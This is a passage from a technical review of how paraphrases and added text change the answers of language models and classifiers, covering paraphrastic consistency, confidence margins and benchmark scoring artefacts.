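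The same subtraction for paraphrases that kept the answer would give a baseline. If rewording makes the models slightly less confident in general, part of the change in confidence at flips is unrelated to the change of answer.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends comparing two models by analysing the difference on each question rather than the difference between overall scores. This paired analysis is more precise because variation in question difficulty cancels out. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a paired analysis that also averages out the noise in individual predictions can detect differences several times smaller in controlled experiments.

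The five paraphrases of a hypothesis are not independent observations, and treating them as if they were would make the result look more certain than it is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions rather than individual paraphrases. For the 2024 data, that would mean repeatedly drawing items at random, each with all of its paraphrases, and recalculating the drop each time to see how much it varies.

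### What the average hides

Even a paired drop would summarize thousands of flips in a single number. Suppose σ averages 0.35 after a flip. Every flipped answer might have a top probability of about 0.82, or half might be near-ties at 0.51 (σ = 0.236) and half near-certain errors at 0.99 (σ = 0.464). Anywhere from none to about three quarters of the flips could have a top probability of 0.99 or more with the same average σ.

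This matters when confidence is used to catch flips. Suppose a system refers any answer with a top probability below 0.9 to a person. If all flipped answers are at 0.82, it catches every one. With the half-and-half mixture, it catches only the near-ties and misses the errors with the highest confidence. If the threshold were lowered to 0.8, the system would catch nothing in the uniform case but would still catch half of the mixture.

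Classifiers of this generation could give a wrong label a probability close to 1. In Williams and colleagues' study of ANLI, BART-large gave the correct label an average probability of only 0.12 on one set of items that require reasoning, while its average entropy was 0.25 bits out of a possible 1.58. An answer with 0.96 on one label and 0.04 on another has about the same entropy. The model was therefore usually wrong on these items, and mostly very confident. ANLI is deliberately adversarial, so this doesn't show how common such errors are among flips, but it does make the half-and-half mixture a realistic possibility.

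The full distribution of σ for flipped answers would distinguish the uniform case above from the mixture, and even quartiles would help. In the uniform case, all three quartiles would be 0.35, whereas in the mixture the lower quartile would be 0.236 and the upper 0.464. *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021) plots quartiles of entropy for NLI models on sentences with scrambled words.

### What the drop says about understanding

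Arakelyan and colleagues see the drop as a further sign that NLI models have "limited knowledge of compositional semantics". They suggest that this limitation can reduce confidence and so lead to inconsistent predictions. The measurement supports only the much narrower claim that the models were, on average, less confident in answers that a paraphrase changed than in their other answers.

A model's confidence and its answer both come from the same three probabilities, so a drop in confidence doesn't cause the answer to flip. Something that shifts the probabilities can affect both, and σ doesn't identify what that is.

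The flips, not the drop in confidence, are the evidence of limited understanding. If the models had stayed at 0.97 through every flip, a change as small as "upon" to "on" would have moved them from near-certainty in one label to near-certainty in another. That would have been a worse sign for their grasp of meaning than what Arakelyan and colleagues found. If the drop still appears in a paired comparison, it is therefore mild evidence in the models' favour, since it would mean that their probabilities partly reflect how difficult the examples are.

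Random variation between wordings would also produce a drop in confidence. As an example, we can ignore the third label and assume that the correct label's lead varies normally across many wordings of the same hypothesis, with a mean of 2 logits and a standard deviation of 1.5. About 9% of wordings then lead to a wrong answer. The correct label leads by 2.3 logits on average when the answer is right, but the other label leads by only 0.7 on average when it is wrong. Confidence is lower after a flip in this example because swings large enough to produce a confident error are rarer than swings just large enough to change the answer.

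This example doesn't explain why wording affects the model. The cause could be poor knowledge of how meanings combine, or it could be strong sensitivity to particular words, which would be a lexical problem rather than a compositional one. On items that divide human annotators, a flip may not reflect a defect in the model at all. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare different types of rewording, such as paraphrases that replace one word and paraphrases that rearrange the sentence. The 2024 experiment pools all types of rewording.

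The experiment provides some evidence that the overall amount of rewording doesn't cause the flips. Arakelyan and colleagues converted the hypotheses and their paraphrases into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their content, and found an average cosine distance of 0.04 between them. The distances were distributed almost identically for paraphrases that flipped the answer and those that didn't, which the researchers take to mean that both kinds were equivalent to the original. Since the flips didn't come from unusually distant paraphrases, the cause may lie in the items themselves or in the specific words that changed.

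The confident answers also need caution, because a model can produce the right label without recovering the relation between the sentences. Arakelyan and colleagues describe the paraphrases that kept the answer, where σ rose slightly, as cases in which the model did recover it. However, *UnNatural Language Inference* found that NLI models such as RoBERTa-large and BART-large accepted many examples with their words in random order, which destroys most of the structure that compositional semantics depends on. Since the paraphrases reuse most of the original words, a model that relied mainly on individual words could often keep both its answer and its confidence.

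## How often rewording changes the answers of other models

The 2024 experiment tested older classifiers on machine-written paraphrases. Two other studies, which went beyond those conditions, found that correctness on individual questions depends on wording much more than average accuracy suggests. One used paraphrases written by people. The other tested 13 generative models, up to GPT-4.1, which answered questions in their own words.

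### Reasoning problems reworded by people

*How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) introduced ParaNLU, a dataset of 1,000 reasoning problems with two possible answers each. The problems come from four sources, with 250 from each. Three of the sources (δ-SNLI, δ-ATOMIC and δ-SOCIAL) test defeasible inference, where a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. In one problem, a woman throws a bowling ball down an alley, the hypothesis is that she is getting a strike, and the new sentence "The bowling ball falls in the gutter first" makes that less likely. The fourth source, α-NLI, describes two events and asks which of two hypotheses better explains them.

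Crowdworkers saw the whole problem but reworded only the update or the two hypotheses. One of the researchers then checked every paraphrase and kept 7,782, about eight per problem. A paraphrase did not have to be strictly equivalent to the original. "The man saved 10% with a coupon" counts as a paraphrase of "The man got a discount" because it fits the same situation and supports the same answer, even though not every discount comes from a coupon.

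### Paraphrastic consistency

Srikanth and colleagues define paraphrastic consistency as the chance that a model answers two wordings of the same problem either both correctly or both wrongly. Let θ be the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right. Two wordings drawn at random are both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)². Averaged over all problems, this gives

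$$P_C = \mathbb{E}\left[\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2\right] = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\theta(1-\theta)\right]$$

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, θ(1 − θ) is the variance of the score among the wordings of one problem. For a model with overall accuracy A, the variance across all wordings of all problems is A(1 − A), which splits into two parts:

$$A(1-A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\theta(1-\theta)\right] + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

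The first part comes from wording, and the second from some problems being harder than others. Substituting the formula for consistency gives the share that comes from wording:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\theta(1-\theta)\right]}{A(1-A)} = \frac{1-P_C}{2A(1-A)}$$

Suppose a model has 80% accuracy. If it gets 80% of the problems right in every wording and the rest wrong in every wording, its consistency is 1 and none of the variance comes from wording. If it instead gets each problem right in 80% of the problem's wordings, its consistency is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the minimum for that accuracy, and all the variance comes from wording.

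The RoBERTa classifier that Srikanth and colleagues trained falls between these extremes. On δ-SNLI it has an accuracy of 84.6% and a consistency of 90.1%, so wording accounts for 0.099 / (2 × 0.846 × 0.154), or about 38% of the variance in correctness. The same two figures also give the chance that a second wording reverses an answer. The last three columns below follow from the published accuracy and consistency:

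| Dataset | Accuracy | Consistency | Variance from wording | Correct answers that a second wording makes wrong | Wrong answers that a second wording makes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-NLI | 81.5% | 86.3% | 45% | 8.4% | 37% |
| δ-SNLI | 84.6% | 90.1% | 38% | 5.9% | 32% |
| δ-ATOMIC | 77.9% | 87.1% | 37% | 8.3% | 29% |
| δ-SOCIAL | 87.8% | 91.9% | 38% | 4.6% | 33% |

The flip rates for correct answers are close to the 5.5% that Verma and colleagues found with one paraphrase per item. Wrong answers are much less stable. RoBERTa would have avoided about a third of its errors if the problem had been worded differently, so a single error is weak evidence that the classifier can't solve the problem.

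These figures come from reweighting the problems to match the ordinary test set. Srikanth and colleagues chose problems across the full range of RoBERTa's confidence in the correct label, so difficult problems are heavily over-represented. Without reweighting, accuracy on the δ-SNLI sample is only 53.8%, consistency is 74.8%, and wording accounts for 51% of the variance.

They may also slightly understate the effect of wording. If the researchers put each problem's observed θ directly into the formula, the result includes pairs of a paraphrase with itself, which always agree. With eight paraphrases per problem, these pairs are an eighth of the total. Removing them would lower consistency on δ-SNLI to about 89% and raise wording's share of the variance to about 43%.

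High consistency is no use without accuracy. On α-NLI, a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases had a consistency of 100% but an accuracy of 52%, close to guessing. RoBERTa was also highly consistent after fine-tuning on 5% or less of the training examples, because it gave the same answer to every example and so rewording couldn't change it. It became less consistent as it learned the task. More pretraining, the general training on text that comes before fine-tuning, raised both accuracy and consistency. Consistency rose fastest up to about 100 million tokens.

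Answers may flip because the original sentences contain words that give away the answer, and paraphrasing removes them. To test this, Srikanth and colleagues trained a second RoBERTa on the update sentences alone. If it labelled an update correctly without the rest of the problem, the sentence probably contained such a clue. On δ-SNLI, the full classifier's consistency was 91.4% on problems with a likely clue and 84.0% on those without. The corresponding figures were 87.4% and 86.5% on δ-ATOMIC, and 90.9% and 93.5% on δ-SOCIAL. Since answers also flipped on problems without a likely clue, lost clues can't be the whole explanation. The sorting is rough, though, because with only two labels the second classifier must have got many updates right by luck.

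### Human and automatic paraphrases

Srikanth and colleagues also generated 7,295 paraphrases automatically, using a paraphrasing system and a version of GPT-3, and checked them by the same standard. RoBERTa was more consistent on these than on the human paraphrases in every dataset except δ-SOCIAL. The human paraphrases changed more of the words and sentence structure. The people who wrote them had also seen the whole problem, while the programs had only the sentence to reword.

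This suggests that the 2024 fooling rates, which come from automatic paraphrases, would be higher for rewordings by people. Srikanth and colleagues also considered the 2024 test of mutual entailment for their own data but rejected it, and they call it "extremely stringent".

But only that strictness makes a change of label a contradiction. The discount and the coupon are different facts, and a model needs to know something about shopping, as well as English, to see that they support the same answer. Gaps in that kind of knowledge may explain part of the extra inconsistency on human paraphrases.

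### Why ParaNLU measures correctness instead of confidence

Srikanth and colleagues chose not to measure how much a model's confidence varies between wordings. They argue that the probability a model gives the correct answer depends on both its understanding of the wording and its ability to solve the problem. A probability of 0.55 could mean that the model misread the sentence, or that it understood it but couldn't work out the answer.

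That is a good reason not to conclude much from confidence on a single wording. It is a weaker objection to comparing confidence across wordings of the same problem, because only the wording changes. Correctness on a single wording also mixes the same two abilities, and ParaNLU separates them by comparing correctness across wordings.

Measuring only correctness also loses information. A drop in the probability of the correct answer from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a changed answer, but a drop from 0.99 to 0.51 does not. ParaNLU therefore shows how often answers flip but not how confident the model is in the new ones.

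### Thirteen generative models

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 generative models on four benchmarks: SimpleQA (obscure facts), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Decoding was deterministic, so differences between answers should come from the wording rather than random sampling.

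Average accuracy across the rewordings was usually within five percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest change was 7.3 points. Results on individual questions were much less stable. Faghih and colleagues compared each model's result on the original wording with its most common result across the paraphrases, and the two differed for up to 23% of questions. Up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. Both maxima come from the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B. Its 23% represents 30 of the 129 MATH-500 questions in its results, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1.

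Averages hide these changes because gains and losses cancel out. Qwen3 1.7B answered 65 of 385 TruthfulQA questions correctly in the original wording. It lost 22 of them and gained 22 others when its answers were decided by majority vote over the paraphrases, so its accuracy didn't change.

These are the shares of originally correct answers that were no longer correct by majority vote:

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
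|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.5% | 13.2% | 6.9% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.3% | 5.8% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 26.9% | 6.9% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | none correct | 27.1% | 16.0% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 32.6% | 10.7% | 3.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning mode | 40.6% | 4.4% | 2.5% | 2.1% |

Some of the SimpleQA rates are based on very few answers. Llama 3.1 8B got only ten questions right, and three of those answers changed. On the two factual benchmarks, "no longer correct" also includes declining to answer. GPT-4o declined 56% of SimpleQA questions in the original wording and 66% by majority vote, so many of its changes may be from a correct answer to declining, which is a less serious failure than a new wrong answer.

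Larger models changed fewer correct answers. In the Qwen3 family, the rate on GSM8K falls from 16.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.2% at 4 billion, then levels off. Size helped little in the 2024 experiment, but its models covered a much narrower range of sizes. Reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering, also lowered the rate on every benchmark except SimpleQA. Longer reasoning can correct an arithmetic mistake, but it may not help a model recall a fact it barely knows.

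The 2024 fooling rate counts an item if any one paraphrase changes the answer, which is a lower bar than a majority vote. The closest equivalent here is based on the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording. GPT-4.1 gets 38.3% of SimpleQA questions right in the original wording but 25.0% right in every wording, so it fails at least one rewording of about 35% of the questions it originally got right. The same calculation gives 23% on TruthfulQA. Both figures are well above the 12.9% that the 2024 classifiers averaged on MultiNLI, but the tasks differ and open-ended answers can go wrong in more ways.

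Faghih and colleagues' tables conflict on this point for the mathematics benchmarks. One table gives 70.0% as the share of GSM8K questions that GPT-4.1 answers correctly in every wording, and another gives 87.2%. The 47% maximum is also doubtful. It is the share of Qwen3 0.6B's GSM8K questions with conflicting results, but a breakdown of the same model's results puts that share at 64% for questions it originally got right and 66% for those it got wrong, and the overall share must lie between those two figures. The majority-vote figures agree with each other, so they are safer to use.

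The paper also reports how often two randomly chosen wordings of a question give different results. When an answer can only be right or wrong, this rate is one minus paraphrastic consistency, so the results can be compared with those on ParaNLU. GPT-4.1's consistency on GSM8K is about 92%, and wording accounts for roughly 43% of the variance in its correctness, similar to RoBERTa's share on ParaNLU. On MATH-500, its consistency is about 97%, and wording accounts for only about 17% of the variance.

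### Whether the reworded questions were equivalent

GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and each one had to pass three filters. It had to share less than 80% of its words with the original, GPT-4.1-mini had to judge that the request was unchanged, and the bart-large-mnli classifier had to label each version as entailing the other.

That classifier is BART-large fine-tuned on MultiNLI, the kind of model whose flips Arakelyan and colleagues measured. It is an odd choice for deciding which paraphrases preserve meaning, particularly because it was trained mainly on statements and the benchmarks consist of questions. Unlike in the 2024 experiment, though, none of the 13 models tested filtered its own paraphrases except GPT-4.1-mini.

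Five annotators checked about 1,250 pairs of questions. They agreed with the filters on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K. Each question has about eight paraphrases, so if the 7.6% disagreement on GSM8K reflects flawed paraphrases spread at random, nearly half of its questions have at least one.

The accuracy figures for GSM8K also suggest that some paraphrases were flawed. For all 13 models, from Qwen3 0.6B to GPT-4.1, average accuracy across the wordings was 3 to 6 points below accuracy on the original wording. If sensitivity to wording were the main cause, weak models should have lost much more than strong ones. The losses would be similar across models if about one paraphrase in twenty had changed the problem, for example by dropping a condition.

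Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with GPT-5 as an additional judge, which raised agreement with the annotators to about 98%. They conclude that the pattern is unchanged, which is true for weak models. The share of questions on which the original result differed from the majority rose slightly for Qwen3 0.6B, from 17.7% to 18.8%, but fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Flawed paraphrases may therefore account for a third to a half of the already small effect on GSM8K for the strongest models.

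### Larger surveys and newer models

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, reworded about 53,000 multiple-choice questions five times each and gave them to 34 models. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. The stable ranking is consistent with the other results, because a test can rank models roughly correctly even when many of their individual answers depend on wording.

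None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026. *Brittlebench* (2026), which covers both open-weight and commercial models, reports that changes that preserve meaning can lower scores by up to about 21% and account for up to half of the variance in performance. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) cites the same benchmark for a drop of up to 12% in frontier models, so the size of the worst case is uncertain. Both figures are maximum drops in score, so they don't show how many correct answers became wrong.

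GPT-4.1 changed 1.9% of its correct answers on GSM8K, where its accuracy was 94%, and 11.3% on SimpleQA, where its accuracy was 38%. Newer models will probably change fewer correct answers on these benchmarks because the questions are easier for them, but they could still be just as sensitive to wording on questions near the limit of their abilities.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

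Some of the measured sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. A common method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model gives the options as the next piece of text and counts the most probable option as the answer, without having the model write a reply. If the prompt leads the model to start its reply with "The answer is" or "I have chosen", the model may give every option letter a tiny probability at that point. The score then depends on small differences between these probabilities, and a different prompt can change those differences even if the model would have written the same answer to both prompts.

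In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation with seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates per benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they compared option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when the model wrote its answer and another language model graded it. This change also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. For MATH, where the automatic scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, the scorer and the grading model gave similar results. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models.

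The wording of the answer options causes a similar problem. Janeiro and colleagues trained an English model and a Spanish model on the same documents, with one set translated from the other. On a set of easier science questions, the English model scored 5.3 points higher when the models chose by comparing option probabilities, but the two scored almost the same (33.1% and 33.2%) when they wrote their own answers. For the English model, replacing only the correct option with its most probable paraphrase raised accuracy by about 8 points. Picking the best of several wordings can only help the correct option, so only the size of the gain is informative. Similar effects appeared in models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

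This objection applies to the survey by Lunardi and colleagues, who took the most probable next token as the model's answer. Four of their 34 models, of different sizes and from different developers, had identical accuracy on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%. The method probably read off the same option number for all four models on every question, which would make them appear perfectly robust to paraphrase.

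The classifiers in the 2024 experiment and RoBERTa on ParaNLU can only output one of a fixed set of labels, so a scorer can't mark a correct answer wrong because the model worded it differently.

Faghih and colleagues graded free-form answers, which removes most of the objection for generative models. For mathematics, they compared the final values, treating 0.25 and 1/4 as equal. For the factual questions, four language models graded each answer, and a grade counted only if at least three of them agreed, including both of the stronger ones. Some grading error remains, and it affects some of their measures more than others. If 2% of grades were wrong at random, about 17% of questions with nine wordings would show a conflict even if the model's answers never changed, but a majority vote over the same nine grades would almost always be right. Grading error is therefore much less likely to explain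 the majority-vote flip rates than to explain the share of questions with any conflict.

Individual answers remained unstable in Hua and colleagues' data even with better grading. Their conclusion rests on average accuracy and rankings, and their templates changed the instructions and format around a question but not the question itself. They had people grade the answers to a sample of 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, and only 73% of the questions received the same grade every time. Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely changed between templates, but it answered 7 of the 50 sampled questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, this happened on 24 of 50.

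## Whether confidence before rewording predicts a changed answer

A rewording that shifts a model's scores is most likely to change an answer that scored only slightly higher than the next best one, and the new answer will often have a small lead too. This is the simplest explanation of why confidence drops when an answer changes. It follows from the arithmetic of the scores and assumes nothing about what the model knows. Several studies support the claim that less confident answers change more often, though only one of them tested it by rewording the questions. There is much less evidence on how confident the new answers are.

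### The margin before and after a flip

Suppose that only two labels compete. The correct one leads by m logits, and a rewording reduces that lead by s. The answer flips if s is greater than m, and the wrong label then leads by

$$m' = s - m$$

The new margin is smaller than the old one whenever s is less than 2m. Confidence therefore falls at a flip unless the rewording shifts the scores by more than twice the original margin. In this invented example, three different rewordings each change the answer from entailment to neutral:

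| | Logits (entailment, neutral, contradiction) | Top probability | Margin | Shift (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 3 | |
| Flip, confidence falls | 2, 2.5, 0 | 0.59 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Flip, confidence unchanged | 1, 4, 0 | 0.94 | 3 | 6 |
| Flip, confidence rises | 0, 5, 0 | 0.99 | 5 | 8 |

Any shift between 3 and 6 logits gives a wrong answer with a smaller margin than the original answer had. If a third label becomes the runner-up, the new margin is even smaller.

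Whether flipped answers lose confidence on average also depends on the items' original leads. Suppose a rewording takes 3 logits off every lead, and leads of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 are equally common. The first three items flip, and their new answers lead by 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The average lead for these items is 1.5 both before and after rewording. But comparing the flipped answers with the whole original set, as the 2024 averages apparently do, would show confidence dropping by half, because the original average for all six items was 3.

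The flipped items lose confidence if near-ties are rarer than clear leads. If one item has a margin of 0.5, two have 1.5 and three have 2.5, the same shift lowers their average margin from 1.83 to 1.17. The 2024 classifiers were very confident in most of their original answers, so near-ties were probably rare. In that case the margin account predicts a real drop on the flipped items, in addition to the apparent drop that comes from comparing different items. The same reasoning works when shifts vary in size, as long as their size doesn't depend on the original margin.

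### A bound that holds for any classifier

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove a general limit on which answers can flip. Let Δ be the list of changes in the logits, one per label, and let a be the original answer. If the answer changes, then

$$m \le |\Delta_a| + \max_{j \ne a} |\Delta_j| \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert$$

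where ‖Δ‖, the displacement, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For another label to catch up, the original answer's logit has to fall, the other label's has to rise, or both, by a total of at least m. For a given displacement, this total is largest when one logit falls and the other rises by the same amount, which is where the √2 comes from. In the third row of the table, the changes are −3, 3 and 0. The displacement is 4.24, and √2 times that is 6, exactly the shift.

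Kalita and Singh experimented on images, which they rotated slightly, blurred, brightened or compressed. But the inequality holds for any set of logits, including those of an NLI classifier. It guarantees that an answer stays the same if its margin is greater than √2 times the displacement. An answer with a smaller margin may or may not change.

The same argument limits how confident a wrong answer can be after a flip. If the wrong answer has a margin of m′, then m + m′ can't exceed √2‖Δ‖. Going from a 3-logit lead for the correct label to a 3-logit lead for a wrong one requires a displacement of at least 4.24, while a flip from the same lead to a near-tie could need only about half that.

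A bound of this kind doesn't rule out that confident items also tend to shift more, which would cancel out their advantage. In Kalita and Singh's image classifiers, however, the displacement was almost uncorrelated with the margin (−0.02 for the convolutional networks), so the images that flipped were mostly those with small margins.

### Evidence from language models

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues had already linked confidence to stability in language models in *ProSA* (2024). They tested three chat models on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of five-option questions, using 12 prompt templates. The templates changed the instructions around each question, for example by assigning the model a role, but not the question itself. Each question's sensitivity score was the share of template pairs in which one template led to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. A question that a model got right under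 11 of the 12 templates scores 0.17, and one that it got right under nine scores 0.41. In all three models, confidence was highest on the most stable questions and lower on the sensitive ones.

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is essentially a reflection of the model's confidence, but their evidence doesn't fully support this because they averaged the top probability over all 12 templates, including the ones that changed the result. Suppose a model is 90% confident under six templates and, after a flip, 50% confident under the other six. Its average is 70%, so the question looks uncertain even though the model was as confident under the first six templates as it is on a stable question. A drop in confidence at flips could therefore produce the whole correlation between low confidence and sensitivity. To show that confidence predicts flips, researchers have to measure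 confidence before rewording the prompt.

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* tests whether text-only models' initial confidence predicts a changed answer, although it makes small surface edits to French inputs instead of paraphrasing them. It sorts each model's originally correct answers into four equal groups by the gap between the two highest probabilities, and finds that flips are concentrated among less certain items. Because it starts from correct answers, it closely parallels the 2024 selection of items.

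The most detailed results on rewording come from medical models that answer questions about X-rays. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a model that takes both images and text, on yes-or-no questions such as whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs. The main test set has 861 questions, with about five paraphrases each from *PSF-Med* (2026), a benchmark of reworded medical questions. The researchers calculated entropy from only the logits for "Yes" and "No" at the start of the reply to each original question. With only two answers, entropy always rises as the margin between their logits shrinks, so ranking the questions by either measure gives the same order.

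After being fine-tuned to be both accurate and consistent, the model answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but at least one paraphrase changed its answer on 114 of the 861 (13%). The entropy of the original answer predicted these changes with an AUROC of 0.823, which means that a random question whose answer changed would have higher entropy than a random question whose answer didn't about 82% of the time.

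Variations of the test gave similar results. The AUROC was 0.821 on 196 questions from a second collection of X-rays and averaged 0.828 over five separately fine-tuned versions of the model. A different medical model, LLaVA-RAD-7B, reached 0.83 after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning it scored 0.95, but this is misleading because it answered "yes" to about 90% of the questions. A model like that rarely changes its answer, and the few answers it does change are its least confident ones.

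Some paraphrases called for a different answer. For example, "Can you rule out X?" should get the opposite answer to "Is X present?" Sadanandan and Behzadan repeated the analysis without these paraphrases, using labels assigned by fixed rules. The number of questions with a changed answer fell only from 114 to 104, and the AUROC was 0.826. People had individually reviewed a paraphrase for only 28 of the 861 questions, so other flawed paraphrases may remain.

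The AUROC could also be lower for the kind of flip that the 2024 experiment counted. The medical study counts any change of answer, including from wrong to right. The model's wrong answers tended to have high entropy, and in Srikanth and colleagues' results on ParaNLU, wrong answers changed much more often than correct ones. Part of the 0.823 may therefore come from unstable wrong answers. An AUROC for the originally correct answers alone would show whether it does, but the medical study doesn't report one.

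### Shifts that favour one answer

A third group of results comes from adding text without rewording the question. For *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested four models on four benchmarks, with about 30,000 yes-or-no questions in total about images, such as whether an object was present. They inserted a random sentence unrelated to the image. The share of answers that changed ranged from 2% to 42%, depending on the model, the benchmark and how the prompt introduced the sentence. The highest share was for Qwen2-VL-7B on the MME benchmark, when the prompt described the sentence as possibly related to the image. Without that description, only 4% of the model's answers changed.

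Answers with small margins changed most often, in every model and benchmark, and the rate fell as the margin grew. But the changes also had a direction. In most settings, the extra sentence made the models less likely to answer "Yes". Wang and colleagues found that the new margin was roughly a straight-line function of the old one:

$$m_{\text{new}} \approx a\,m_{\text{old}} + b$$

In this formula, a positive margin favours "Yes" and a negative one favours "No". For the model LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether objects are present, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. The extra sentence roughly halved the margin, then moved it about one logit towards "No". By this formula, a "Yes" stays "Yes" only if its original lead was at least 1.05 / 0.55 = 1.9 logits, or about 87% of the probability shared between the two answers, while a "No" stays "No" however small its lead.

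Two equally uncertain answers can therefore have very different chances of changing. Predicting whether this kind of added text will change an answer requires knowing both the answer and the model's confidence in it.

The line also predicts how confident the new answers will be. After a flip, it predicts that "No" will lead by at most 1.05 logits, or about 74% of the probability. If "Yes" originally led by 0.7 to 1.9 logits, "No" ends up with a smaller lead, so confidence falls. If "Yes" led by less than 0.7, the shift is more than twice the original lead, so "No" ends up with a larger lead and confidence rises. The line accounts for about 90% of the variation in the new leads, so some flips will fall outside these limits.

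The number of flips behind this example is uncertain. In the main results, this model's flip rate on POPE was 2.3% when the prompt described the sentence as possibly related. In a later set of tests, which appears to use the same setting, it was 16.5%. The first figure may be based on the model's written answers and the second on the sign of the margin. In the later tests, 3.7% of answers changed when the sentence came before the question instead of after it.

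A model's original confidence may predict which answers change, but not how confident it is in the new ones. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, Chen (2026) tested three language models on syllogisms by adding learned prefixes, which are strings of numbers optimized to push the model towards a chosen answer. This is a deliberate attack, very different from a harmless rewording. For the two Qwen models, simple formulas based on the type of answer and the original margin often predicted which correct answers would change, but generally not the new margins. Even the success in predicting changes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prefixes changed between 53% and 90% of the targeted answers on new wordings and prompts, so a formula that always predicted a change would often have been right.

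### What the margin leaves unexplained

The margin account applies to any model whose scores vary with wording, even one that only counts words, so it gives no reason to attribute the drop to a failure to understand how word meanings combine. It also doesn't explain why a harmless rewording shifts the scores at all. If a model's scores depended only on what the sentences meant, a paraphrase wouldn't change even an answer with a lead of 0.1 logits. A flip requires both a small enough margin and a large enough shift, and the original confidence measures only the margin. When a model goes from a lead of 3.5 logits for the correct answer to a lead of 1.5 for a wrong one, the rewording has moved the difference between their scores by 5 logits, and the margin account doesn't explain why the shift was that large.

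One model can change its answers less often than another because its margins are larger or because paraphrases shift its logits less. Before fine-tuning, MedGemma-4B was right on 79% of the 861 original questions but changed its answer on 74% of them under at least one paraphrase. Fine-tuning reduced that to 13%. Larger margins in a more accurate model could explain some of this improvement, and so could smaller shifts, which the training was meant to produce. Sadanandan and Behzadan don't separate the two effects, which would require comparing how much the same paraphrases change the logits before and after fine-tuning.

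The size of a change to the input poorly predicts how much the model's output shifts. Kalita and Singh found that, on one set of small images, compression changed the pixels only about half as much as brightening did, but it changed 21.7% of the answers, compared with 2.8% for brightening. In the 2024 experiment on text, the paraphrases that flipped an answer were likewise no further from the original in embedding space than those that didn't.

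Wang and colleagues propose a partial explanation for the effect of added text. Language models use attention to weigh the parts of their input, and the weights at each step add up to one. An extra sentence takes some of that weight from the image and the question, which would shrink the original margin, and it may also push the model toward a particular answer. To test this, they estimated the shift caused by added text on one set of questions and reversed it on another. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, this reduced the share of changed answers from 16.6% to 6.1%, so much of the effect was a consistent shift across questions.

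A paraphrase replaces words instead of adding a block of unrelated ones, and the replaced words differ from item to item. A single correction is therefore unlikely to work for every paraphrase, and the attention explanation doesn't directly apply.

### Using confidence to catch flips

Low confidence in the first answer is a warning sign that takes little compute to check, because the system doesn't have to generate any paraphrases. In the medical study, Sadanandan and Behzadan had the model answer only the 80% of questions with the lowest entropy and leave the rest to a doctor. Among the questions it answered, the error rate was 3.3%, down from 8.6% on the full set. The share whose answer would change under a paraphrase fell from 12.1% to 5.7%.

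The model would pass about 172 of the 861 questions to a doctor. These include about 65 of the 104 questions with unstable answers, so the model would still answer about 39 of them. Entropy caught a larger share of the wrong answers, about 51 of 74. But the model would also withhold about 120 correct answers, many of them stable.

A stricter threshold misses fewer flips but leaves more questions for the doctor. When the researchers chose the threshold on half of the data and applied it to the other half, 1.6% of the accepted answers were unstable, but the model answered only 21% of the questions. They recommend choosing a new threshold at each hospital, because one that works on one collection of X-rays may not work on another.

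A confidence threshold misses the cases where rewording changes a fairly confident answer. Sensitivity to wording is most serious in these cases, because the rewording must have caused a large shift. Rewording the question and checking whether the answer changes can catch some of them, but it requires running the model again for each new wording.

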